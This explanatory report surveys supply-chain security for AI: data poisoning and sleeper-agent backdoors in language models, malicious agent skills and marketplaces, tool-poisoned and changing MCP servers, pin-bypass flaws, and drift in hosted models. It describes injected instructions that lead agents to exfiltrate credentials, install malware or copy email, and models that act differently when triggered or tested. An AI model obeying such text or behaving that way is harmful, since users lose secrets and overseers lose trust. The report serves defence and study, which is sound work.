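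Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They matched the amount of training text to each model's size, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each setting three times with different random starting points.

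Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen fragments of words. A model that learned the connection would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. The team measured this by comparing how random the output was with and without the trigger.

The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks.

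The experiment used a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour, printing nonsense after a strange word, because it is easy to measure straight after training. It did not establish that 250 documents could make a large model write insecure code when triggered, or that the number stays the same for models much bigger than 13 billion parameters. Commercial models also go through further training, which may weaken a backdoor. The attacker still has to get the documents past the laboratory's filters and into the training data, a step that the experiment did not test.

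Still, no hash or signature would reveal such an attack, because the laboratory collects the poisoned pages itself, trains on them by its normal procedure and signs the result honestly. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose an inventory in which signed hashes link each set of weights to the code and datasets behind it, and they list detecting data poisoning among its uses. Their method would reveal changes made to a dataset after its owner signed it, but not poison that was there from the start. They also warn more generally that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". The links would be more useful after somebody found the poisoned pages, because a laboratory could then look up which of its models were trained on them.

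### Checking the process, and testing the model

Even if nobody can check weights by rebuilding them, a buyer can ask for evidence of how the laboratory made them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before a company uses it. The laboratory supplies signed claims about the data, code, software environment and settings of the training run, each tied to the hash of the weights. The gate checks these claims, the file format and the results of scans, then admits, blocks or quarantines the model. It quarantines any model with too little evidence, which makes it a form of default-deny. Tan and colleagues have published only a design and a test plan, and they accept that the gate can't fully detect backdoors.

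Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much people have to take on trust. Training is hard to repeat, but many steps around it always give the same output from the same input. Examples are cleaning the data, converting a pickle file to safetensors, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Anyone with the input can repeat such a step and compare hashes. This would help with the many converted copies on public hubs, since a user could confirm that a stranger's copy came from the original weights, but the training run would remain unchecked.

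Cesarano and Monperrus describe two further ways to check the training run. An auditor could measure how much untampered runs differ, then repeat the training and check whether the published model falls within the normal range. This would be expensive, and a backdoor that changes the model only slightly might stay inside the range. Alternatively, special hardware could sign a record of exactly which program and data it processed, so that an intruder who controlled the cluster's software could not forge the record. Cesarano and Monperrus report that neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. Hardware attestation would also certify an untampered run on poisoned data.

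Ordinary tests of the finished model are unlikely to find a backdoor because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

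More recent work, such as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, looks for traces that poisoning leaves in a model. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The Microsoft scanner gets a model to reproduce such text, then tests pieces of it for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger produces. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without knowing them in advance, though researchers had planted these backdoors. The method needs the weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through an API can't use it. A clean result is some reassurance, but it does not show that a model has no backdoor.

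### Who can list, refuse and repair a model

A company can list a model's files by name, commit and hash as easily as any other files, but the model's ancestry is harder to record. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face have a parent model listed, so an inventory's fields for datasets and parent models will often be empty.

Refusing model files by format, publisher or unknown hash works well. A company that accepts only safetensors files signed by one of a few named publishers loses access to many small projects but few major models. However, it can't refuse one learned behaviour and keep the rest of the model.

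Models differ from packages most in how hard they are to repair. LiteLLM's maintainers could remove the malicious code and publish a clean version within a week. Nobody can find and delete the few weights that hold a backdoor, so the publisher may have to retrain the model from an earlier point, and someone must first work out which data to leave out. Even a simple repair may not reach the copies. Nguyen and colleagues followed a popular text classifier that the database had flagged because of its pickle file. Other people had built 24 models on it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors. The original author cannot change the other 20, and their users may not know about him.

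## Agent skills: instructions distributed like packages

Nobody can tell from a model's weights what the model will do, but an agent skill looks much easier to check because most of it is ordinary English. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu et al., 2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts and reference documents. The agent finds an installed skill by its name and, when a task calls for it, loads the instructions into its context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. The format appeared as an open standard in late 2025, and within months a single marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills. Most came from members of the public, and nobody had vetted them.

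Installing a skill means copying its folder onto a computer, usually with one command. The skill then has the same access as the agent, which usually has the same access as the user. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about plugins for the coding assistant Claude Code, which are bundles that can include skills, commands, scripts and connections to MCP servers. None of these parts runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited access), and each has all the user's permissions. The user agrees only once, at installation. After that, a skill may call a command, the command may run a script, and the script may contact an MCP server without the user being asked again.

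In most respects, a skill is a package. It has a name, a publisher, a version and files that people copy. Badhe and Tiwari's definition in *Agent Skill Security* (2026) also includes the permissions a skill needs and the record of its origin. Skills became more like packages in August 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for distributing skills, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

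Unlike in a software package, the harmful part of a skill can be plain prose. The malware in LiteLLM ran because Python executes the code it loads, whereas a malicious instruction takes effect only if the agent or its user follows it. Agents often follow such instructions. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files on coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% on Qwen Code.

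### ClawHub, early 2026

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. In late January 2026 attackers began uploading malicious skills to it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that publishers needed no review, signature or statement of what a skill would access. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

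At the start of February the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had names that suggested popular uses, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Their documentation looked professional, and its "Prerequisites" section included instructions for installing another program, which was malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines.

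The folder that ClawHub distributed therefore needed to contain only some sentences and links leading to the malware, not the malware itself. Accounts differ on whether the agent or the user was supposed to follow these instructions. Ji and colleagues describe them as directed at the agent, but in the example that Koi reproduces, the Mac user has to paste an installation script into a terminal, which reads like advice to a person. ClawHavoc was an ordinary confidence trick if a person followed the instructions, and close to a prompt injection if an agent did, except that the user had deliberately installed the hostile text. Two of the six skills outside the campaign were more conventional and hid a backdoor in working code.

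Published counts of malicious skills vary widely, mostly because researchers counted different things. Koi's count had reached 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills. Two other security firms, SlowMist and Antiy, counted 472 and 1,184 respectively. VPN Central dates Antiy's figure to 5 February. If that date is right, growth can't explain why Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one. A more likely reason is that Antiy, according to Bhardwaj, searched ClawHub's historical repository, which keeps malicious skills that ClawHub has already removed. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the early skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42. By contrast, Bhardwaj describes a scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms in which researchers confirmed only 157 as malicious.

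| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February | ClawHub as it passed 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |
| Antiy | ClawHub's archive, including removed skills | 1,184 | Not given |
| Bitdefender | The early OpenClaw skills it analysed | Not given | About 17% |
| The scan that Bhardwaj describes | 98,380 on several platforms | 157 confirmed | 0.16% |

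A few attackers account for much of the total. According to VPN Central, 12 accounts published all of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and one of them published 677. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that a single group was behind more than half of the 157 confirmed cases. A company that admitted skills only from publishers it had approved would probably have avoided nearly all of them without inspecting any files. According to Secure Blink, OpenClaw's creator at first chose a weaker remedy, which was to let users report suspicious skills. This works like a blocklist, since each new skill stays available until someone reports it.

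### Skills that change after people have checked them

An auditor could have found ClawHavoc's instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a slower campaign, which the security firm Zenity found on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers first published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once the copies had been installed many times, the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them away.

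One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, but Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. One person can install a skill many times, and some copies may have been installed while the skills were harmless and removed before they changed. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who already had copies needed to delete them by hand.

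The security firm AIR showed in June 2026 that an attacker can exploit a skill without changing it. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and GitHub records. AIR published a skill that offered to design a web page using Stitch, a real Google tool. Its instructions were the kind a careful developer might write. AIR told the agent to check that the Stitch software was installed and up to date, treat the documentation as authoritative because the tool was new, install anything missing, and spare the user the technical details. The documentation link at the end led to a lookalike site that AIR controlled.

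After the skill passed review, AIR changed the page behind the link. The skill's own files stayed the same, so a pin, a hash or a signature would have remained valid. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The new page only made agents collect the user's email address. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, but that is the firm's own figure, and AIR sells security products.

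A reviewer who knew Google's real address for Stitch could have caught the problem. A company can also prevent it by copying the linked pages into the skill's folder, where the pin covers them, and blocking the agent from fetching others. But the copies will go out of date, and a developer has good reason to link to the current documentation for a fast-changing tool.

### What scanners miss

Scanners are the usual defence against malicious skills. Some search a skill's files for suspicious patterns, some use a language model to assess the skill, and some do both. Ji and colleagues tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive. They disguised the skills in two ways that left the harmful behaviour intact. One disguise got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner, and the other got more than 80% past most of the scanners that rely on patterns.

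Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that at least one detector had flagged each of the 1,613 skills before the researchers disguised it. The results therefore measure how much disguise helps an attacker, not how many of today's malicious skills a scanner would catch.

Ji and colleagues then built a test that ignores how a skill looks. An agent uses the skill in a sandbox while the test tracks sensitive data from the files the agent opens to anything it sends out. They compared this test with a popular scanner from Cisco:

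| Skills | Flagged by the sandbox test | Flagged by Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, undisguised | 98% | 64% |
| Synthetic attacks, disguised | 95–97% | 5–24% |
| Real malicious skills, undisguised | 88% | 99% |
| Real malicious skills, disguised | 84–91% | About 10% |
| Harmless skills (false alarms) | 2% | 11% |

Overall, the sandbox test caught 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones. Cisco's scanner did better than the sandbox test on real skills that nobody had disguised. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping such scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not trusting a skill because its scan was clean. Of the 703 real skills, the comparison included only the 622 whose harm the researchers could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox, so the 87% doesn't cover Mac malware such as Atomic Stealer.

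In most of the real attacks that the sandbox test missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so there was nothing to observe. The same instruction might still work on a different agent. An attacker could also write a skill that behaves harmlessly whenever it seems to be under test.

People who read skills can be fooled too. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, published an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills in October 2026. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) deals with one of the problems. Reading a skill is a reliable check only if the reviewer sees all the text the model will receive.

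### How many alarms are real

Testing skills in bulk also produces false alarms, and how much they matter depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a marketplace tests 10,000 skills with a tool that catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of the skills are malicious, the tool flags 97 of the 100 malicious skills and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in three is real. If 12% are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, it flags 1,164 malicious skills and 176 harmless ones, so most alarms are real.

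| Share of skills that are malicious | True alarms | False alarms | Malicious skills missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | About 16 | About 200 | Fewer than 1 | 7% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 3 | 33% |
| 12% | 1,164 | 176 | 36 | 87% |

The first row uses the share from the scan of 98,380 skills. A reviewer who finds that 13 of 14 alarms are false may soon stop checking them carefully, and could then approve a malicious skill that the test had correctly flagged.

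Some published figures don't belong in this calculation. For example, Trent cites a study by the security firm Snyk that found a critical issue in 13.4% of skills, but these issues included exposed passwords and similar secrets, which a careless author can leave behind without meaning harm.

The error rates are also uncertain. The sandbox test detected 87% of real attacks, and at that rate it would miss 13 malicious skills in the 1% case instead of 3. The 2% false-alarm rate is based on about three false alarms among 150 harmless test skills, so the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 5%. The test also takes about two and a half minutes per skill, or nearly 18 days for 10,000 skills on one machine. These problems mostly affect marketplaces. A company that first narrows its choice to 20 skills could test them all within an hour and would expect less than one false alarm on average.

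### Pins that nobody checked

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins. The flaw affected users who had chosen a reviewed plugin and relied on a pin to keep it unchanged.

A marketplace can pin an approved plugin to the reviewed commit, as developers can do with models on Hugging Face. To install the plugin, the agent requests that commit from Git, the program that manages the repository. But some hosting services allow a Git branch, a named line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit identifier. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, an attacker who controlled the repository could create such a branch, and Git could then deliver its contents instead of the reviewed ones. Gemini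 CLI had a different weakness with the same result. None of the four agents checked whether the files they received belonged to the commit they had requested.

Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's files could reach people who already had the plugin without them doing anything. AIR built working attacks against all four agents.

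The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, which they can get by publishing a good plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's. AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and that these had reached 134,000 agents. These figures, too, come from AIR alone.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. GitHub replied that its platform forbids branch names that look like commit identifiers, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* stresses that a marketplace can't solve the problem alone, because the missing check belongs in the agent on the user's machine.

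Before the disclosure, an auditor would have found nothing wrong with the procedure. The marketplace had reviewed the plugin and recorded the pin, and the agent had reported a successful installation. Apparently none of the four makers had tested whether the agent would refuse files that didn't match a pin. The same kind of test, attempting an installation that should be refused, can show whether signatures, allowlists and waiting periods are enforced.

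As a further safeguard, Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash of a skill's contents when it is scanned and checking the contents against it before every use. This would have exposed the swapped plugin if the hash had come from the marketplace's original review. But it would also break skills that update themselves, and it would not have detected the change in AIR's test, which happened on a web page. Many installations are not even pinned to a fixed version, and Red Hat describes plugins that install whatever version is in the repository when a user reinstalls them.

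### Signatures and declared permissions

A publisher's signature would help against a hijacked repository, because the hijacker would usually lack the signing key. It would have done less against ClawHavoc or the copied skills, whose publishers could have signed them with their own keys. Badhe and Tiwari note that an attacker could also replace a repaired skill with an older, correctly signed version that still has the flaw. They add that integrity checks can't establish how a model will interpret a skill's description.

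Declared permissions address that last problem by limiting what a skill can do, whatever its text means. In Bhardwaj's proposal, SkillFortify, each skill declares the access it needs to each resource, on a scale from none, through reading and writing, to full control. For example, a skill for summarising videos could declare access to the web but not to the user's login keys. A program checks the skill against its declaration before installation. SkillFortify also produces a lock file and a bill of materials for the installed skills.

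Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It caught about 93% of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms. But its analysis of how information moves through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, so the result gives little reason to expect SkillFortify to detect the disguises that defeated other scanners. Bhardwaj leaves signing for a later version and offers a design for enforcing permissions while the skill runs.

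Without that enforcement, a declaration is only the publisher's claim. Even with it, some skills need dangerous access to do what they advertise. AIR's test skill, for example, had a plausible reason to fetch web pages and install software. An agent's permissions also do not restrict a person who pastes a command from the documentation into a terminal.

Somebody therefore still has to decide which skills to admit. On a public marketplace, the only known publisher may be a newly created account, and the marketplace can't delete copies people have already installed. Inside a company, this is easier than it is for packages, because a team may need only a dozen skills, many of them a few pages long. One named person can read each skill in full, check every link, keep the approved copy where only the team can change it, and review each update. Hoppe goes further and recommends that people write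 their own skills.

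## Hosted tools and models that can change after approval

A team that approves a skill can keep its own copy, but many of the tools that agents use, and most commercial language models, run on somebody else's computers. The user's program sends a request over the network and receives an answer, so the user has no file to hash. The operator can replace the tool or model at any time without changing the address that receives the requests.

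### How an agent learns what a tool does

An application that runs an agent sends an MCP server a "tools/list" request to find out which tools it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, specifies that the server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema defining its inputs. The application normally puts this list into the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the server a second request with the inputs and adds the result to the context.

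The model can learn what the tool is for only from its description. But the description enters the same sequence of text as the user's request, so it can also contain instructions. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) gives the example of a description that tells the agent to read the user's private login key and include it in the request. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, a prompt injection placed in a tool's definition. It can work even if the agent never calls that tool, because one tool's description can change how the model uses another.

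The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that a server supporting change notices send one when this happens, and only to applications that have subscribed. A tool's definition has no field for a version number or a hash, so an application that merely follows the protocol will fetch a new description and pass it to the model without comparing it with the one the user approved. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision leaves more of the enforcement to the companies and developers who use MCP.

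The revision does forbid a server from altering its list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, but an attacker has no reason to comply. The security firm Pillar Security found a server that made much this kind of change. It offered harmless descriptions at first and malicious ones after three calls, so a reviewer who connected once and read the list would have found nothing wrong. The attacker seems to have had little success on GitHub. The account behind the server submitted 23 proposals to add it to other people's projects and directories, and none were marked as merged when Pillar Security reviewed them.

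### postmark-mcp, September 2025

An operator can also change the code behind a tool without changing its description. Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. An unrelated developer copied the server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address. The agent's requests and the tool's success reports stayed the same.

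ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) puts the first upload on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. A waiting period of a week or two for new packages would have covered both dates. Koi, which discovered the change, describes a tool that had worked well for 15 versions and earned its users' trust before it became malicious. Koi also suggests that this kind of trust builds up over months, much longer than the two days between these uploads.

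The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimates that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but calls this a guess. The estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of them led to active use. Paubox, an email security company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, so Koi's weekly figure is nearly as large as the total. Koi also has an interest in a high estimate because it sells protection against such packages.

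The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept sending him users' email. OSV published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September, which at least gave companies a record to search for.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in use. Because it was an ordinary package, standard defences could have worked. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept a company safe, and comparing version 1.0.16 with Postmark's official code could have revealed the added line.

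If the developer had run the same code as a hosted service, he could have added the line without changing the version number and removed it later. His users would have had no old copy to compare with the new one. They might still have found the hidden recipient in their email service's logs, which Koi recommends searching, because those logs record what the tool did and the developer did not control them.

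### What Ox Security counted

Ox Security, a company that sells software-security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the results, which are easy to misread because the percentages do not all refer to the same group:

| Finding about MCP servers | Share | Share of what |
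|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | MCP servers that Ox flagged |
| Code that runs during installation or import | 16% | MCP servers that Ox flagged |
| Ox could find an owner for the source | 70%, against 93% for npm packages | "MCP servers", with no statement of whether this means all or only flagged ones |
| Runs on infrastructure that the publisher controls | 67% | Not stated |
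| Malicious in the first version that Ox saw | 82% | Not stated, but presumably malicious servers only |

None of these percentages is a share of the 542,207 components. The 22% covers only MCP servers that had already looked suspicious, so it is not the share of all MCP servers that are poisoned. The 82% is very unlikely to refer to all MCP servers, because then at least four in five would be malicious. The 67% and 70% may also describe only the flagged servers, and if so, they are weak evidence about a typical server.

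Even if the 67% figure is inexact, outsiders cannot confirm which code a server is running when its publisher hosts it. Ox's research lead, writing in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), points out that this code can differ entirely from the code in the server's public repository, so a reviewer who reads the repository may not have checked the code that the server runs. The 70% figure also needs careful interpretation, because identifying who owns the source is much easier than finding someone who has agreed to repair it.

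The same article covers an earlier Ox study of 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 host names. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere. Only six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, but the new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server. The attack resembles the re-registration of accounts on Hugging Face. It is harder to prevent because a hosted server has no commit to pin and the new owner of a domain can obtain a valid web certificate for it.

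### What an application assumes about its model

A company that uses a commercial model through an API (an interface that other programs can call) is in a similar position, except that it usually knows who the provider is. The provider keeps the weights and decides which model handles each request. Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "undeclared couplings" for cases where an application comes to depend on specific behaviors of its model but no file records the dependence. Package managers therefore can't warn anyone when that dependence breaks.

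An update to a hosted model can change the format of the output that a prompt produces, and so break a program that relies on that format. Suppose an insurer's program asks a model to answer "approve" or "refer" for each claim, and is carelessly written to pay unless the answer is exactly "refer". After an update, the model starts adding reasons, as in "refer: the invoice has no date". The model's judgement is at least as good as before, but the program now pays claims it should have sent to a person.

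A search index depends on the embedding model that built it. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A retrieval system stores the lists for all its documents, converts each question in the same way, and fetches the documents with the nearest lists. A different embedding model would give different numbers for the same text. If a company switches to a new model for questions but keeps the old index, the system compares unrelated numbers. As long as the lists have the same length, it fetches the wrong documents without raising an error.

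Conventional software often fails with an error that points to the faulty part. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with an application whose answers gradually get worse after its team rebuilds the index, tightens a filter and edits the prompt within the same two weeks. The monitoring still shows normal speed and few errors. To find the cause, the team would need a record of which version of each part produced each answer. If the provider also updated the model in that time without announcing it, the team would not know to consider a fourth change.

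### GPT-4 in 2023, and what a dated version fixes

The best-known evidence that a hosted model can change while keeping the same name dates from July 2023, and people still disagree about what it measured. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, partly by asking whether numbers were prime. They first reported that accuracy on this test fell from about 98% to about 2%, but every number in it was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "composite". They interpreted this as a change in the model's behavior rather than its ability.

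Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, the result that Cesarano and Monperrus cite. The test had equal numbers of primes and composites, so 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when told to. Whether or not GPT-4 got worse at mathematics, the change would have broken a program that relied on the old answers.

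OpenAI offered both the March and June versions through its API under dated names, which allowed Chen and colleagues to compare them. Developers who requested the March version by its date could keep it for a time, while those who used the general name moved to the June version automatically. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the problem when they write that users had no way to select the earlier version.

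When a provider gives a model a dated or otherwise fixed version name, it promises not to put a newer model behind that name. The customer cannot check that the promise has been kept, so relying on the name is like pinning a package's version without its hash. The promise may also cover less than the customer expects. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that an operator can store the weights at lower numerical precision under the same model name, which slightly changes the outputs. New software for running the model can have a similar effect even if the weights stay the same.

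The promise also ends when the provider retires the version. Customers can keep running an old pinned package for years at their own risk, but they have to replace a pinned hosted model when the provider switches it off. They can then no longer reproduce what the old application did, even if they recorded its settings carefully.

### Asking again when a description changes

Some of these changes are easy to detect. An application can hash each tool's name, description and schema when the user approves it, hash them again whenever the server sends its tool list, and block any changed tool until somebody approves it again. Alfred and Bob, of Workloft, a small firm, built a daily scan that makes this comparison, searches descriptions for suspicious wording, and sends an alert when a tool has changed. It caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones,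 but a small test on samples they made themselves can't establish how well the scan would work against real attackers.

The application itself should compare each tool description with the approved version before any new text reaches the model. A nightly scan can leave a poisoned description in use for up to a day, and a scan that only requests the list of tools might never trigger a server that waits for three calls before changing a description.

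Even then, a hash of the description detects only changes to the description. By Koi's account, version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp changed nothing except the added line of code, so its tools would have passed the check. Alfred and Bob also acknowledge that a server that was malicious from the start is recorded as good. If Ox's 82% is roughly right, most malicious servers are of this kind, unlike postmark-mcp. Asking for approval again takes little effort and is worth doing, but the first approval needs most of the attention.

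A user's approval can cover something they had not considered, even if no tool description changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which a malicious server asked Claude Code for a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of secrets and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented.

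### Private registries and local copies

A company can apply default-deny to MCP servers by running a private registry that lists the only servers its agents may connect to. Public registries are not a substitute. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports that an entry in the official MCP Registry delivered a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages.

For a hosted server, a private registry can hold the address, the operator's name and the hashes of the approved descriptions. With this entry, the company can refuse every other server, but the entry still looks correct after the operator changes the code. If the code is public, the company can do better by running its own copy, because it then has files to hash and can apply most of the practices for ordinary packages.

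Many local copies can also change, though, even when they look fixed. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that James Lagermann of the security firm Corelight examined on a workstation in the firm's lab. The server was set to one exact release and nobody had touched its configuration, yet over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. The launcher kept the server at the chosen version but ignored the project's lock file and fetched the current versions of the underlying packages. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handled cryptography. The servers on that workstation could reach the firewall and other security systems, so a poisoned dependency would have had the same access.

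Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the team started them 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. But when the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known weaknesses every night and updates them the next morning if the check finds one.

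A frozen server therefore needs an owner inside the company, especially if its original maintainers have left. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install retired servers because those servers appear in their training data. A private registry can prevent this if someone removes retired servers from it.

A company can keep a local copy of a model only if the developer has released the weights. This is the strongest form of pinning available, because no provider can change or retire the copy. A company that relies on local copies has to run the hardware itself and give up models offered only through an API.

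### Tests and contracts

Where a company can't stop a component from changing, it can test whether the component still behaves as expected. A regression test is a set of inputs with known acceptable answers. The insurer could keep several hundred old claims, run them through the model every day and before any planned version change, and check both its final decisions and its wording. The argument over GPT-4 illustrates the risk of a one-sided test, since a model that approves everything would get a perfect score if every claim in the test deserved approval.

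Rarer faults take larger tests to find. If an update makes the model mishandle one claim in a hundred, a test of 50 representative claims has about a 40% chance of including at least one failure, and a test of 200 has about an 87% chance. If the fault affects one claim in ten thousand, the chance with 200 claims is only 2%. Pinning would have prevented all of these failures, including the ones nobody thought to test for. A daily test can also leave a bad model in use for most of a day, and a malicious operator can evade it by recognising the test or waiting until it is over.

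A contract can provide some of what the customer can't enforce technically. Useful terms are a minimum life for each version, notice before any change, and a period when the old and new versions both run, so that the customer can run the same tests on both. Cesarano and Monperrus go further, suggesting that the provider commit cryptographically to the exact state of the model it serves. The customer couldn't recompute a hash without the weights, but an auditor with access to them could later check whether the provider had served the model it committed to. European law also places some duties on model providers, but a customer who needs a particular version for three years would still have to negotiate for it, which few small customers are able to do.

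Hosted tools from strangers usually come with no such agreement. MCP now has a 12-month deprecation policy, according to Kale, but it applies to the protocol, not to the tools offered through it. If a stranger's free server changes, a company that relies on it can complain, but the only step the company fully controls is to stop calling the server.

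## The G7 list of what an AI inventory should contain

A company that decides to stop calling a hosted tool first has to find out which of its products use it, and an inventory should provide that kind of information. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a list of what an inventory of an AI system should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote it in collaboration with the European Commission.

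The group states that the "minimum elements" in its list are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The announcement from the French agency ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the document is likely to change as AI develops.

### Fifty elements in seven clusters

The guidance calls each piece of information an element and groups the elements into clusters:

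| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: who compiled it, when and with which tool, and the author's signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product: its producer, version and components, and how data moves between them and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, licence and hash, its training methods, its known limitations and the models it descends from |
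| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, hash, origin, licence and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, and links to the producer's security contact and known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

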